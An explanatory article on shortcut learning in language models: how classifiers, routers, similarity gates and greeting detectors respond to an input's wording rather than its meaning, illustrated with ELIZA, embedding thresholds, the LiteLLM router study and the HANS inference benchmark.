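# Shortcut learning in language models: responding to the wording of an input or to its meaning

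## What a shortcut is and how a system chooses its response

A shortcut is a decision rule that works on a system's training and test data but fails when the task stays the same and some incidental feature changes. Shortcut learning is the tendency of machine-learning systems to acquire such rules. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, used the term to group failures that researchers had described separately, for instance as dataset bias or as the Clever Hans effect (named after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching its questioner). Most of their cases concern images. One classifier detected pneumonia well in X-rays from the hospitals in its training data but surprisingly badly in X-rays from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, partly from a metal token visible on the scan, and could guess reasonably well from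 that because pneumonia rates differed between hospitals.

In text, the incidental feature is often the wording. A language model is a program that learns from a large body of text to predict missing or following words. Developers then adapt it to sort messages, answer questions or hold a conversation. In their review *Shortcut Learning of Large Language Models in Natural Language Understanding*, Du, He and colleagues (2022) argued that such models may rely on biases and artifacts in their datasets, which significantly reduces their robustness. A system that responds to certain phrases can score well on a benchmark (a standard set of test items) that contains those phrases, but fail when someone makes the same request in other words.

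### Wording and meaning in one example

Suppose a customer types "flights from New York to Florida" into an airline's chat window. The surface form is the message's words, their order, the punctuation and the layout. The concept is the meaning it shares with every other way of making the same request, here that the customer wants to fly from New York to Florida. "Which planes go down to Florida from New York?" is a paraphrase, a text with the same meaning in different words. "Flights from Florida to New York" is a lexical distractor, a text that shares most of its words with the original (here all of them) but differs in meaning. Zhang, Baldridge and He (2019), in *PAWS*, used this pair of routes as an example of texts that paraphrase detectors of the time could not tell apart.

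Suppose that nearly all of the airline's past customers lived in New York and asked about flights to Florida. An assistant could ignore word order, show the southbound timetable whenever "flights", "New York" and "Florida" occur together, and be right about nearly every message in the company's records. That rule is a shortcut, and it would give the wrong timetable to a customer in Miami who asks about flights from Florida to New York.

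Whether a rule counts as a shortcut depends on what people wanted the system to do. A spelling checker is meant to respond to the surface form of words, so relying on surface form is not a shortcut there. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that the intended solution depends on who is judging, but add that people usually have clear expectations about it.

### Why training produces shortcuts

Developers train a model by showing it examples, computing a loss (a number that grows with the model's errors) and adjusting the model to reduce the loss. If two rules *f* and *g* give the same answer on every training example, their losses are equal, L(*f*) = L(*g*), so the loss does not favor the intended rule. The model usually ends up with whichever rule training reaches more easily.

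In a small demonstration, Geirhos and colleagues trained a simple network to distinguish pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three features could therefore tell the pictures apart: the shape, its position, or the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. The network learned to use position. It did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement but fell to random guessing when the experimenters moved the shapes.

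The new pictures with the old arrangement correspond to the way most developers test their models. They shuffle the available data, train on one part and test on the rest. This guards against a model that has merely memorised its examples, but not against a shortcut, because a regularity that runs through the whole dataset is present in both parts. Exposing the shortcut requires an out-of-distribution test, which uses data from a different source or with a different construction. In the taxonomy of Geirhos and colleagues, a shortcut is a rule that passes the ordinary test and fails the out-of-distribution test.

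It is less settled why the unintended rule is easier to learn, and the answer varies with the model and the data. According to Geirhos and colleagues, the most common loss function for classifiers tends to make a network stop learning once it has found a simple predictor, and the usual training procedure favours simple functions. They add that the network's design also matters, since a convolutional network could not have learned the position shortcut at all. For text, *Learning Shortcuts* (Bihani and Rayz, 2024) cites earlier studies which found that the loss falls fastest when a model focuses on the most frequent words, which include many of the shortcut features, and that models pick up most shortcuts early in training.

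More data does not necessarily help. If the people who wrote the examples habitually used certain words with certain answers, a larger set from the same writers will contain the same patterns, called annotation artifacts. Geirhos and colleagues therefore recommend that, by default, researchers not credit a model with a higher ability when a shortcut can adequately explain its result. This seems right as a burden of proof, but it does not settle whether a particular model has the ability, and they acknowledge that networks can acquire such abilities.

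### The path of an input through a deployed system

In a product, the language model is often only one of several components that a message meets. A response layer is a component around the model that decides how the system answers, for example with a stock reply, with a refusal or with a call to a certain model. A router is a response layer that chooses which model or workflow handles the input. Varangot-Reille, Bouvard and colleagues, in *Doing More with Less*, a survey of routing methods, write the choice as an optimisation. For a query *q*, the router picks the model *M* with

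R(*q*) = arg max *s*(*q*, *M*), subject to *C*(*q*, *M*) ≤ *B*,

where *s* scores how well the model is likely to answer, *C* is the cost of asking it and *B* is the budget. Most routers make this choice before any model has written an answer, so they have to estimate *s* from the query alone. It is here that the wording of the query can come to stand in for its difficulty or its subject.

Such components are widely used. OpenAI's *GPT-5 system card* describes a router that chose between a fast model and a slower reasoning model based on the type of conversation, its complexity, the need for tools and explicit intent, such as the phrase "think hard about this". OpenAI retired GPT-5 from ChatGPT in February 2026. GitHub's *Auto mode in Copilot Chat available for all users* (2026) describes a mode that selects a model based on the complexity of the task and the current state of the servers.

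Other response layers serve safety. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, automated classifiers check every request to the company's Fable models and pass many flagged requests, such as some in virology, to a less capable model. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that a retrained classifier reduced these switches for biology by about 85% in Anthropic's tests. Anthropic had made the first version broad on purpose, so the drop is not evidence of a shortcut. But a different model could now answer a patient's question about a lab result solely because the classifier changed.

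A response layer can base its decision on listed words, on embeddings, on hidden states, or on named concepts that it predicts first.

A word list needs no training. A developer writes down "hello" and "good morning", and the program sends a stock greeting whenever an input contains one of them. Anyone who reads the code can see that the program responds to the wording of the input.

An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, so that a program can compare texts by distance. The usual measure is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two embeddings treated as directions in space, which is 1 when they point the same way. A typical component compares a new message with stored examples and acts if the similarity exceeds a fixed threshold. Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, read the code of nine such components and found thresholds from 0.30 to 0.95.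 Closeness is meant to indicate similar meaning, but how far it does depends on the model that produces the embeddings.

Hidden states, also called activations, are the numbers a language model computes for a piece of text at each of its layers. Each token (a word or part of a word) has its own list of numbers, and a whole sentence can be represented by averaging these lists or taking the last one. A probe is a small classifier that predicts a property of the text from these numbers. The simplest kind multiplies the hidden state *h* by a matrix of learned weights and adds a constant, *z* = *Wh* + *b*, and the largest entry of *z* gives the answer. A working probe shows that the hidden states carry information about the property, but they also carry information about the wording. Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, trained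 probes to identify the input token. These were highly accurate in the earliest layers, lost accuracy towards the middle of the model and partly regained it later. A probe trained to detect that the user is greeting may therefore be detecting the token "hello" instead.

A component that uses named concepts first predicts something a person could check, such as "this is a medical question", and a separate rule then maps that concept to a response. Varangot-Reille and colleagues describe similar routers, which infer the field a query belongs to and send the query to a model for that field. The intermediate step makes errors easier to find, but the component still learns to predict the concept from examples and may rely on their wording instead of their meaning.

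### Two tests

These designs alone don't show whether the system responds to meaning, so one has to test it, mainly in two ways. The first is to give the system a paraphrase *p* of the original message *x*, which should get the same response. The second is to give it a lexical distractor *d*, which keeps all or nearly all of the wording of *x* but changes the meaning, and should get a different response. If *r* is the response, the system passes when *r*(*p*) = *r*(*x*) and *r*(*d*) ≠ *r*(*x*). For embeddings and hidden states, which have distances instead of responses, Rizwan and colleagues ask that *x* and *p* be closer to each other than either is to *d*.

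*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) introduced closely related tests, "invariance" and "directional expectation", as part of a toolkit called CheckList. One invariance test replaced place names in messages to airlines, for example "Cuba" with "Canada", which should make no difference to whether the message is friendly or hostile. The rating from Google's commercial sentiment service changed in 20.8% of cases. A new place name does alter the meaning of the sentence, but an invariance test only has to keep constant the part of the meaning that bears on the response.

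Either test can mislead on its own. A system that always gives the same answer passes the first one perfectly. If the airline assistant replied to every message with the southbound timetable, paraphrasing a request would never change its answer. Frias found a component in a production system that behaved this way. It was meant to raise an alarm when a rewritten instruction no longer meant the same as the original. It accepted all 15 faithful rewrites, but also all 56 that had changed the meaning. One of those changed "withhold the study drug" to "administer the study drug" and received a similarity score of 0.96, well above the 0.60 below which the component would raise an alarm.

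Training can also push a model in this direction. In *Balanced Adversarial Training*, Chen, Ji and Evans (2022) call a model fickle if it changes its answer when the meaning stays the same, and obstinate if it keeps its answer when the meaning changes. They trained two language models, BERT and RoBERTa, to judge whether one sentence follows from another, randomly replacing words with synonyms during training. The table gives the share of attempted word swaps that produced an error.

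| Model and training | Errors after synonym swaps | Errors after antonym swaps |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, ordinary training | 37% | 57% |
| BERT, with synonym swaps | 11% | 63% |
| RoBERTa, ordinary training | 31% | 56% |
| RoBERTa, with synonym swaps | 10% | 67% |

The synonym column on its own would have looked like a clear success. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) had earlier shown the same kind of trade-off for images. Both goals are still worth pursuing together. When Chen and colleagues trained BERT to keep synonym versions close to the original and push antonym versions away, the errors fell to about 26% for synonyms and 34% for antonyms. Both were lower than with ordinary training, though the synonym error was still well above the 11% in the synonym column.

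The second test has the opposite weakness, because a system that reacts to every edit will pass it. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, changed the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and the model DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer in 14.9% of them. When they merely paraphrased one sentence of each question, it changed its answer in 14.1%. The difference is well within chance, so the first figure alone is not evidence that the model is sensitive to gender. They recommend comparing every meaningful edit with a paraphrase that alters about as many tokens. When they applied this method to an earlier study that had reported effects of patients' gender and writing style, only 5 of 120 comparisons remained statistically significant. The method still detected a real gender bias in a different task, classifying people's occupations from short biographies.

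People usually reverse an instruction by changing a word or two, but restate it by writing a new sentence. In Frias's material, natural reversals had a word overlap of about 0.72 with the original (shared words divided by all the distinct words in the two texts), while full restatements had an overlap of only about 0.06. A test set with only these two kinds of pair therefore confounds meaning with wording. In 13 of 18 comparisons on such a set, the embeddings scored every reversal as more similar to the original than every restatement.

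Frias therefore wrote pairs for all four combinations of close or distant wording and same or opposite meaning. When overlap in wording was held equal, the probability that a pair with the same meaning outscored a pair with the opposite meaning ranged from 0.44 to 0.82, where 0.5 is guessing. This suggests that some of the embedding models did capture a good deal of meaning, which the unbalanced test had hidden. Each task had only ten pairs of each kind, so the exact figures are less reliable than the finding that the test's design affected the results.

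The edits also need checking, because a small change can preserve the meaning or overturn it. *Invariant Atoms* (2026) gives the example of changing "hunting" to "sleeping" in a request to describe the behavior of domestic cats. Chen and colleagues mention a failed synonym swap, which turned "the whole race of human kind" into "the whole competition of human kind". *Decodability Is Not Validity* (2026) examined reviews that crowd workers had edited to change the opinion on food or service. In 89 of the 529 pairs, most other readers saw no such change, though the sample deliberately included many of these failures. Two language models, used together as judges, caught 84% of the failed edits but also rejected half of the good ones.

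### Wording as evidence of meaning

Responding to surface form and responding to concepts are two ends of a range, because wording is evidence of meaning, and usually good evidence. Most messages that contain "hello" do greet someone. *Increasing Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Forgettable Examples* (2019) points out that in a large set of question pairs from the website Quora, pairs with many words in common are usually paraphrases. BERT reached 91.3% accuracy on that set, but only 32.2% on the PAWS pairs, which break the link between shared words and shared meaning. The 91.3% is still a real measure of how well the model would do for as long as people kept asking questions in the same way.

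One can measure how far a response follows the wording of an input when wording and meaning would lead to different responses. Training can change this. Zhang and colleagues added scrambled pairs like the two flight routes to the training data, and the best models' accuracy on such pairs rose from under 40% to 85%, with no loss on the existing tasks. Models that could not use context beyond neighbouring words failed even with the new examples.

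## Greetings: word lists, similarity thresholds and the model's first token

A chat system that recognises a greeting can answer with a stock reply and skip the language model. Kainan and Zychlinski (2025), in *Do Stop Me Now*, cite a remark by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that polite phrases such as "please" and "thank you" have cost the company tens of millions of dollars. Greeting is also a very simple concept, which makes it useful for comparing detection methods. To detect one, a developer can search the message for listed words, measure how close it is to example greetings, or run the model just far enough to see how its reply is likely to begin.

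### Word lists

Weizenbaum (1966) described ELIZA, a program that held typed conversations in the manner of a psychotherapist. ELIZA scans a sentence from left to right and looks up each word in a dictionary of keywords. Each keyword has a rank, which is 0 by default. The program takes the highest-ranked keyword in the sentence, tries the patterns stored under it until one fits, and fills in a reply template. One pattern matches any sentence with "you" somewhere before "me", so ELIZA answers "It seems that you hate me" with "What makes you think I hate you".

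ELIZA's keyword ranks contain some guesses about meaning. In "I know everybody laughed at me", both "I" and "everybody" are keywords. Weizenbaum ranked "everybody" higher because people who use such words usually have someone specific in mind, so ELIZA can ask who.

The greeting rule is much cruder. In the script that Weizenbaum printed with the paper, HELLO has no rank, one pattern that fits any text, and one reply, "How do you do. Please state your problem". One can work out by hand what the script does with a few new messages:

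| Message | Deciding keyword | ELIZA's reply |
|---|---|---|
| The Hello World program won't compile | HELLO | How do you do. Please state your problem |
| My Hello World program won't compile | MY (rank 2) | Your Hello World program won't compile |
| Hello my computer is broken | COMPUTER (rank 50) | Do computers worry you |
| Hello, my computer is broken | HELLO | How do you do. Please state your problem |
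| Good morning | none | a filler such as "Please go on" |

The third and fourth messages differ only by a comma. Once ELIZA has found a keyword, it discards everything after the next comma or full stop, so it never reaches "computer" in the fourth message. It treats the first message, a lexical distractor, as a greeting and fails to recognize "Good morning" as one.

None of this did ELIZA much harm. Weizenbaum had given it the role of a psychotherapist because a person in that role can plausibly seem to know almost nothing about the world, and he wrote that one of the program's main objectives was to conceal its lack of understanding. A customer who needed help with a broken computer would be less forgiving of a program that didn't understand the problem.

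Word matching was still in use half a century later. *A Talker Ensemble* (Chorowski, Łańcucki and colleagues, 2018) describes Poetwannabe, the University of Wrocław's chatbot, which came joint first in the 2017 Conversational Intelligence Challenge. In that contest, people chatted with programs about a short article. Poetwannabe's modules each proposed a reply with a confidence score, and the chatbot sent the reply with the highest score. For general chat it used, among other things, the ready-made rules of Alicebot, which Chorowski and colleagues call a more developed version of ELIZA. In one sample conversation, these rules supplied the reply to "hello, let us chat!".

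The team wrote a separate rule for foreign greetings because users kept checking whether the bot spoke anything but English. A message counted as a foreign greeting if it was not in English and shared words with any greeting in Tatoeba, a collection of sentences in many languages. If greetings in several languages matched, a trained language classifier helped identify the language. The bot answered "Buongiorno!" with a suggestion, in Italian, to continue in English.

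This rule can easily mistake other sentences for greetings, because greetings contain everyday words. If the stored greetings include the German "Guten Tag", then "An welchem Tag wurde Chopin geboren?" (on what day was Chopin born?) counts as a greeting because it also contains "Tag". Chorowski and colleagues don't report the rule's accuracy. But such a mistake would have done little harm, because the bot answers questions only in English and would have to ask a German speaker to switch languages anyway.

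### Similarity to example greetings

An embedding router uses a few example greetings instead of a word list. It treats a new message as a greeting if its distance from the examples is below a threshold, so a lower threshold is stricter.

*Threshold Optimization*, a user guide from the database company Redis, builds such a route from two examples, "hello" and "hi", with a threshold of 0.5. It also builds a route for farewells, then tunes both thresholds on 32 messages by trying random values. The score is F1, which combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of true cases found, and is 1 for a perfect detector. Tuning raised F1 from 0.438 to 0.562 and lowered the greeting threshold to 0.312. After tuning, the router accepted "hi there", at a distance of 0.296.

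The list is a fairly demanding test of rewording, since only two of its 15 greetings contain "hello" or "hi" as a word. The rest include "howdy", "salutations" and "nice to meet you". But only two of the 32 messages are neither greetings nor farewells, and those are questions about the capital of Britain and the taste of a sweet. Neither resembles a greeting, so the tuning would not penalise a router for accepting "my Hello World program won't compile". The 0.562 was also measured on the messages used to set the thresholds, so it probably overstates the router's performance.

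Another example in the guide does include a lexical distractor. A semantic cache stores answered questions and reuses an answer when a new question is close enough to an old one. The cache held "what is the capital of france?" and had a distance threshold of 0.5. A question about the capital of Britain was at a distance of 0.336, so the cache returned "paris". Redis then tuned the threshold on three questions, including the one about Britain, which lowered it to 0.104. The cache now rejected the British question and still accepted "what's the capital city of france?", which was at a distance of 0.043.

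A single threshold can do this only if every message that should match is closer to the examples than every message that should not:

max *d*(greeting) < min *d*(other message).

If the Hello World complaint is closer to "hello" than "salutations" is, no value of *t* gets both right. This could well happen, since shared words tend to bring embeddings closer together. The developer then has to add examples or change the embedding model. Nobody will notice the problem unless the tuning set contains such a complaint. Aurelio AI's *Threshold optimization*, another routing library's documentation, likewise advises developers to fit their thresholds on a few messages labelled with the right route.

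In *Benchmarking Conversation Routing in Chatbot Systems Based on Large Language Models*, Maksymenko, Kryvoshein and colleagues ran a larger test with Aurelio's library. Their chatbot for an online wine shop had to sort messages into four routes, which were general wine questions, requests for catalogue recommendations, small talk (greetings, thanks and casual remarks) and off-topic messages. They wrote 20 examples for each of the first three routes. For each new message, the router retrieved the five most similar examples, added up their similarities by route and picked the route with the highest total. If that total was below 0.6, the message counted as off-topic. They compared four embedding models with several language models that chose a route based on a description of the routes.

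| Router | F1 on small talk | Accuracy on all routes |
|---|---|---|
| Embeddings: text-embedding-3-large | 0.21 | 57% |
| Embeddings: textembedding-gecko@003 | 0.57 | 74% |
| Embeddings: multilingual-e5-base | 0.63 | 51% |
| Embeddings: text-multilingual-embedding-002 | 0.81 | 86% |
| Language model: Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.67 | 90% |
| Language model: GPT-4o | 0.82 | 91% |
| Language model: GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.87 | 91% |

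The F1 score on small talk ranged from 0.21 to 0.81 depending on the embedding model, even with the same examples and threshold. A threshold that works for one model may therefore be useless for another. With multilingual-e5-base, the router rejected none of the 884 off-topic messages. The best embedding router did about as well on small talk as GPT-4o and took about a tenth of a second per message, while the language models took half a second or more.

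These scores are weaker evidence about greetings than they seem. A language model wrote 297 of the 304 small-talk messages, and their median length was 35 words, much longer than a greeting like "hi". Maksymenko and colleagues wanted the router to understand the same request in different words, and they added spelling and grammar errors to about a fifth of the generated messages. But they did not score matched pairs of original and reworded messages.

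Both kinds of router made errors on messages that mention prices. These messages ended up close together whatever their purpose, and the routers tended to send them to the catalogue. One was the compliment "Wow, you have a really good pricing here", which is small talk. The word "pricing" may have caused the error, or the routers may have identified the subject correctly but missed the customer's purpose. Distinguishing these explanations would require compliments about prices that avoid the usual words for them.

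### The first token of the reply

Kainan and Zychlinski, who work at the software company JFrog, classify the reply that the model is about to give. A language model writes one token at a time, and before each one it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Their method takes the logarithms of these probabilities for the first token of the reply,

*v*(*x*) = (log *p*₁, log *p*₂, …, log *p*ₙ),

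where *n* is the size of the vocabulary. It then finds the three labelled chats with the most similar lists and assigns the new chat to the class that most of them belong to. This can work because stock replies tend to open in a few standard ways, such as "You're welcome" or "I'm sorry". If the class is a greeting or a refusal, the system can stop there and send a stock reply, or pass the chat to a smaller model.

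Kainan and Zychlinski built a set of about 3,000 chats in four classes. For refusals they used AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests, and for ordinary chats they used about 500 instructions from the Alpaca dataset. They used a language model to help extend many of both into longer conversations. For thanks, they replaced the last message in 500 conversations with lines from a set of 250 written by a language model, such as "Thank you for your help!" The greetings were about 30 openings, such as "Hello!" and "Good morning!", with no further request.

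Kainan and Zychlinski tested the method by cross-validation, splitting the chats into five parts and classifying each part using the other four as labelled examples. On five open models (Qwen 2.5 1.5B, Llama 3.2 3B, Gemma 3 1B, Phi-4 Reasoning Plus and an 8B version of DeepSeek-R1), accuracy was between 99.4% and 99.8%, and the F1 for greetings was 1.000. The last two models normally write out their reasoning before they answer, so Kainan and Zychlinski inserted an empty reasoning section to read the first token of the answer itself. With GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, which provide the probabilities of only the 20 most likely tokens, accuracy was 97.4% and 97.9%, and the F1 for greetings was 0.941 and 0.826.

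There were so few greetings that a detector could have missed all of them and still scored about 99% overall accuracy. The perfect F1 is better evidence, but it shows only that about two dozen greetings were enough to recognise half a dozen others from the same short list. The results for thanks have a similar weakness, because each line appeared in about two chats and its copies often fell on opposite sides of the split. Kainan and Zychlinski did not test reworded greetings or lexical distractors, and they left other languages to future work.

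Two of their observations on refusals suggest that the method responds to more than the user's wording. They had copied the Alpaca instructions without the accompanying texts, so some made no sense alone, such as "Translate the sentence below into Japanese" with no sentence below. Many of these landed near the refusals, although they share little wording with requests for harmful help. They also asked three small models for a Black Forest cake recipe, once normally and once with a standing instruction that the assistant could not provide it. The user's message was the same both times, but the instruction moved the result towards the refusals. A word list applied to the user's message could not have distinguished the two cases. This evidence is thin, however, consisting of a plot of a single recipe request and a remark that similar experiments gave similar results.

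The method would also fail if the model itself mistook the Hello World complaint for a greeting, because its first token would reflect that mistake. And a model may well begin with "Hello!" before solving the user's problem, so someone who writes "Hello, my program won't compile" could get a stock greeting instead of the model's answer. The greetings in Kainan and Zychlinski's test contained no requests, so the test could not measure how often this happens.

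### How an ordinary test can favor the word list

In this example with invented numbers, a developer compares a word list with a classifier meant to detect the concept of greeting. The ordinary test has 100 greetings, of which 90 contain a listed word, and 100 other messages, of which two contain one. The list gets 90 greetings and 98 other messages right, or 188 of 200. The classifier makes errors of various kinds and gets 180 right.

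The developer then writes a second test with 100 greetings that contain no listed word, such as "nice to meet you", and 100 messages that contain a listed word but aren't greetings, such as "my Hello World program won't compile".

| Invented test | Word list | Concept classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary messages | 94% | 90% |
| Reworded greetings and lexical distractors | 0% | 90%, if it holds up |

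A developer who ran only the ordinary test would choose the word list. The condition in the last cell matters because the score of a classifier that had learned a shortcut would drop too.

Real customers don't write only messages like those in the second test, so the list's 0% there doesn't predict its accuracy in use. If a share *q* of real messages resembles the second test and the rest resembles the ordinary one, the list is right in 0.94(1 − *q*) of cases and the classifier in 0.90. They are equally accurate when *q* = 1 − 0.90/0.94, or about 4%. A small change in the messages is therefore enough to reverse the ranking, for example if people start to greet the system differently or if it moves to a website for programmers.

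The ordinary test already included ten greetings that contained no listed word and two non-greetings that contained one, and the word list got all 12 wrong. The developer could have found this weakness by scoring those 12 messages separately, without writing any new ones.

### Short replies

Some messages mean almost nothing without the conversation around them. "Yes" can approve a spelling correction or the redesign of a whole program. ELIZA's script has stock replies to it, such as "You seem quite positive", which fits few conversations outside therapy. A component that receives only the latest message cannot distinguish two conversations that end in "yes", and even a perfect detector of concepts would fail because the information is not in its input. The wine-shop benchmark could not reveal this problem because it treated every message as the first in its chat. The first-token method avoids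 the problem because the model computes that token from the whole conversation.

In *Auto Router v1.97*, Lo measured the effect for the company LiteLLM, whose router saves money by sending easy requests to cheaper models. A small language model, gpt-5.4-mini, assigns each request to one of four tiers: simple, medium, complex or reasoning. It used to receive only the current message. In Lo's example, a user asks for a plan to redesign a component and then writes "Yes, go ahead". The router may class this reply as simple, although the reply approves substantial work.

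Lo made 5,600 calls to the classifier on three sets of conversations, varying the number of earlier turns it received from none to ten. On the set of short replies, the classifier assigned 66% to the cheapest tier when it had no history and 30% when it had the two previous turns. Agreement with the tiers that LiteLLM considered correct rose from 50.0% to 87.5%. For 36 replies that make sense only in light of the earlier conversation, agreement rose from 14% with no history to 47% with one earlier turn and 78% with two. More history did not raise it further. Random guessing among four tiers would agree about 25% of the time. The 14% is lower because the classifier tends to treat short messages as easy, which is usually wrong for these replies.

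The 66% and 30% figures also appear in another company's post, Fernandes's *A router that can't see the conversation can't classify "yes"*. Fernandes did not repeat the measurement but credits LiteLLM, which published it on August 4, 2026. Both posts therefore rely on a single measurement by the router's vendor.

Lo acknowledges that the study's main weakness is that its test favors a classifier with access to the conversation history. The people and the model that set the correct tiers followed the rule that a short reply is as difficult as the work it approves, and a classifier that sees the history will tend to follow the same rule. The rule is sensible, but following it does not show that users got better answers. Lo called none of the models in the tiers and estimated their costs from list prices. For the short replies, the estimate rose from $2.87 to $6.79 per 1,000 requests when the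 router saw two earlier turns, so some of its apparent savings had come from sending substantial work to the cheapest model.

LiteLLM's *Public Benchmarks* reports a later test that measured task completion on 21 tasks from Terminal-Bench, in which AI agents carry out jobs on a computer's command line. When the classifier received the last three user messages, the number of solved tasks rose from 14 (66.7%) to 16 (76.2%), and the cost rose by 44%. The same page lists a run in which the router also solved 16 tasks with the classifier reading only the current message, so the gain may be due to chance. Adding the assistant's replies to the history worsened the results and raised the cost, and LiteLLM leaves them out by default.

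## Word overlap in tests of inference and reading

Natural language inference is the task of deciding whether one sentence implies another. Each item consists of a premise and a hypothesis, and the model chooses one of three labels. Entailment means the hypothesis must be true if the premise is, contradiction means it must be false, and neutral means it could be either. A model can often guess the label from the words in the hypothesis, or from how many of them also occur in the premise, without relying on what the two sentences mean.

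### Clues in the hypothesis

Researchers built the large datasets SNLI and MultiNLI by showing crowd workers a premise and asking them to write one hypothesis for each label. For the premise "A woman selling bamboo sticks talking to two men on a loading dock", the entailed hypothesis was "There are at least three people on a loading dock". The neutral one was that she was selling the sticks to provide for her family, and the contradiction was "A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks".

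Nobody should be able to label a hypothesis without its premise. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple classifier on the hypotheses alone. It correctly labelled 67% of the test items in SNLI and about 53% of those in MultiNLI. Always choosing the most common label would give about 35%.

The classifier had learned patterns in how the workers wrote hypotheses. A quick way to contradict a premise is to negate it, so "nobody" and "never" pointed to contradiction. Workers often wrote neutral hypotheses by adding a reason or a purpose, which made them longer. For entailment they replaced specific words with general ones, such as "dog" with "animal". SNLI's instructions may have encouraged this, because they paired a sample premise about two dogs running through a field with the entailment "There are animals outdoors".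 Both "animal" and "outdoors" became strong signs of entailment.

Gururangan and colleagues then tested three models that read both sentences. The best scored 93.4% on the SNLI items that the hypothesis-only classifier had got right and 72.7% on the others. The lower score is still about twice chance, so the model had learned more than the artifacts. Deleting the easy items would not solve the problem, because removing every contradiction that contains "no", for example, would make the word a sign of the other two labels.

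These artifacts are common. *Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Datasets* (2019) cites an earlier finding that hypothesis-only models beat the most-common-label baseline on six of ten inference datasets. The artifacts remain when a language model writes the hypotheses. *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (2025) reports that a hypothesis-only BERT trained on SNLI scored 72% on SNLI and 88% on items written by GPT-4.

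### HANS

Workers also wrote entailed hypotheses by deleting words from the premise. In SNLI, 8.8% of entailed hypotheses consist entirely of words from their premise, compared with 0.2% of the others. This suggests a simple rule:

if words(hypothesis) ⊆ words(premise), answer "entailment".

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, counted 2,158 examples in MultiNLI's training data that support this rule and 261 that contradict it, so the rule is correct in about 89% of the cases where it applies. The exceptions may not prevent a model from learning it, because 133 of them have a negation in the premise only, and a second rule about negation would account for those.

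McCoy and colleagues built a test set called HANS to find out whether models had learned any of three heuristics. Under the lexical overlap heuristic, a model assumes that a premise entails any hypothesis made up entirely of words from the premise. The other two are narrower versions of this rule. The subsequence heuristic covers only hypotheses that are an unbroken run of words from the premise, and the constituent heuristic covers only those that are a complete grammatical unit of the premise, such as a clause.

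They wrote ten sentence patterns for each heuristic, five where it gives the right answer and five where it gives the wrong one. They filled each pattern with different words to make 1,000 pairs, or 30,000 in all. They chose nouns and verbs that make sense together in either order, so that a model couldn't reject a hypothesis like "The book read the student" simply because it is absurd.

The table gives an example of each heuristic failing, along with BERT's accuracy after training on MultiNLI. Guessing would give 50%, because HANS combines neutral and contradiction into one label, leaving two labels in total.

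| Heuristic | Premise | Hypothesis it wrongly accepts | BERT where the heuristic works | BERT where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | The doctor was paid by the actor | The doctor paid the actor | 95% | 16% |
| Subsequence | The doctor near the actor danced | The actor danced | 99% | 4% |
| Constituent | If the artist slept, the actor ran | The artist slept | 98% | 16% |

BERT scored 84% on MultiNLI's own test. On most of the items where a heuristic fails, three older models did even worse than BERT, scoring between 1% and 11%. BERT got none right when the hypothesis only swapped the premise's subject and object, as when "The senators mentioned the artist" became "The artist mentioned the senators".

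HANS is also harder for people than MultiNLI. Crowd workers averaged 76% on it, even after McCoy and colleagues excluded more than half of them for failing simple checks, while three linguists averaged 97%. The crowd workers did about equally well on entailed pairs (75%) and non-entailed pairs (77%), so these heuristics probably did not cause their errors.

BERT's errors on HANS seem to come more from its training data than from its design. When McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 pairs with the same patterns to the training data, an increase of about 8%, BERT scored 100% on every part of HANS. Its accuracy on MultiNLI did not fall.

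A further experiment suggests that BERT had partly learned the patterns themselves. McCoy and colleagues left certain patterns out of some training runs and then tested BERT on the missing patterns. When all the passive premises in the added data were labeled non-entailment, BERT got 0% of the entailed passives right, and when they were all labeled entailment, it got 0% of the non-entailed ones right. BERT had apparently replaced one shortcut with another based on passives. The added data did help on a different test, which used comparisons such as "the cat is not more nasty than the dog". Accuracy there rose from 28% to 73% on short sentences, but only from 26% to 33% on long ones.

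Researchers still use HANS. *UNMASK* (2026) reports that an ordinarily trained BERT scored 9.5% on the lexical overlap items where the heuristic fails. A method that searches for shortcuts and trains the model against them raised this to 54.3%, which is close to guessing. The result varied widely between training runs. *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training* (2026) used HANS to test newer models from the LLaMA and Qwen families.

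### Six shortcuts in larger models

BERT had to learn the inference task from MultiNLI. Larger language models can attempt it from instructions alone, so they need not pick up the habits of one dataset's writers. Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?*, tested whether they still use the same shortcuts. Their test, Shortcut Suite, takes 3,000 items from HANS for each of its three heuristics and adds three changes to 3,000 ordinary MultiNLI items:

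- For negation, they added a supposedly obvious truth that contains a negative word to the hypothesis, such as "and green is not red".
- For position, they repeated a phrase such as "red is red" five times, at the start or end of either sentence.
- For style, a program rewrote the premise in the language of the Bible.

The models tested were GPT-3.5-Turbo, GPT-4, Gemini-Pro, three sizes of LLaMA2-Chat, ChatGLM3-6B and Mistral-7B. Newer models have superseded all eight, so the results may not hold for current models.

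With a plain instruction, GPT-4 scored 85.6% on ordinary MultiNLI items and made no errors on the lexical overlap items that BERT had failed on. It scored 73.5% on items where the subsequence heuristic fails and 80.0% on items where the constituent heuristic fails. Gemini-Pro scored 97.7% on lexical overlap items, but only 48.6% on subsequence items and 47.2% on constituent items. LLaMA2-Chat-13B still behaved much like BERT, scoring 42.2%, 6.0% and 0.8% on the three types in the same order.

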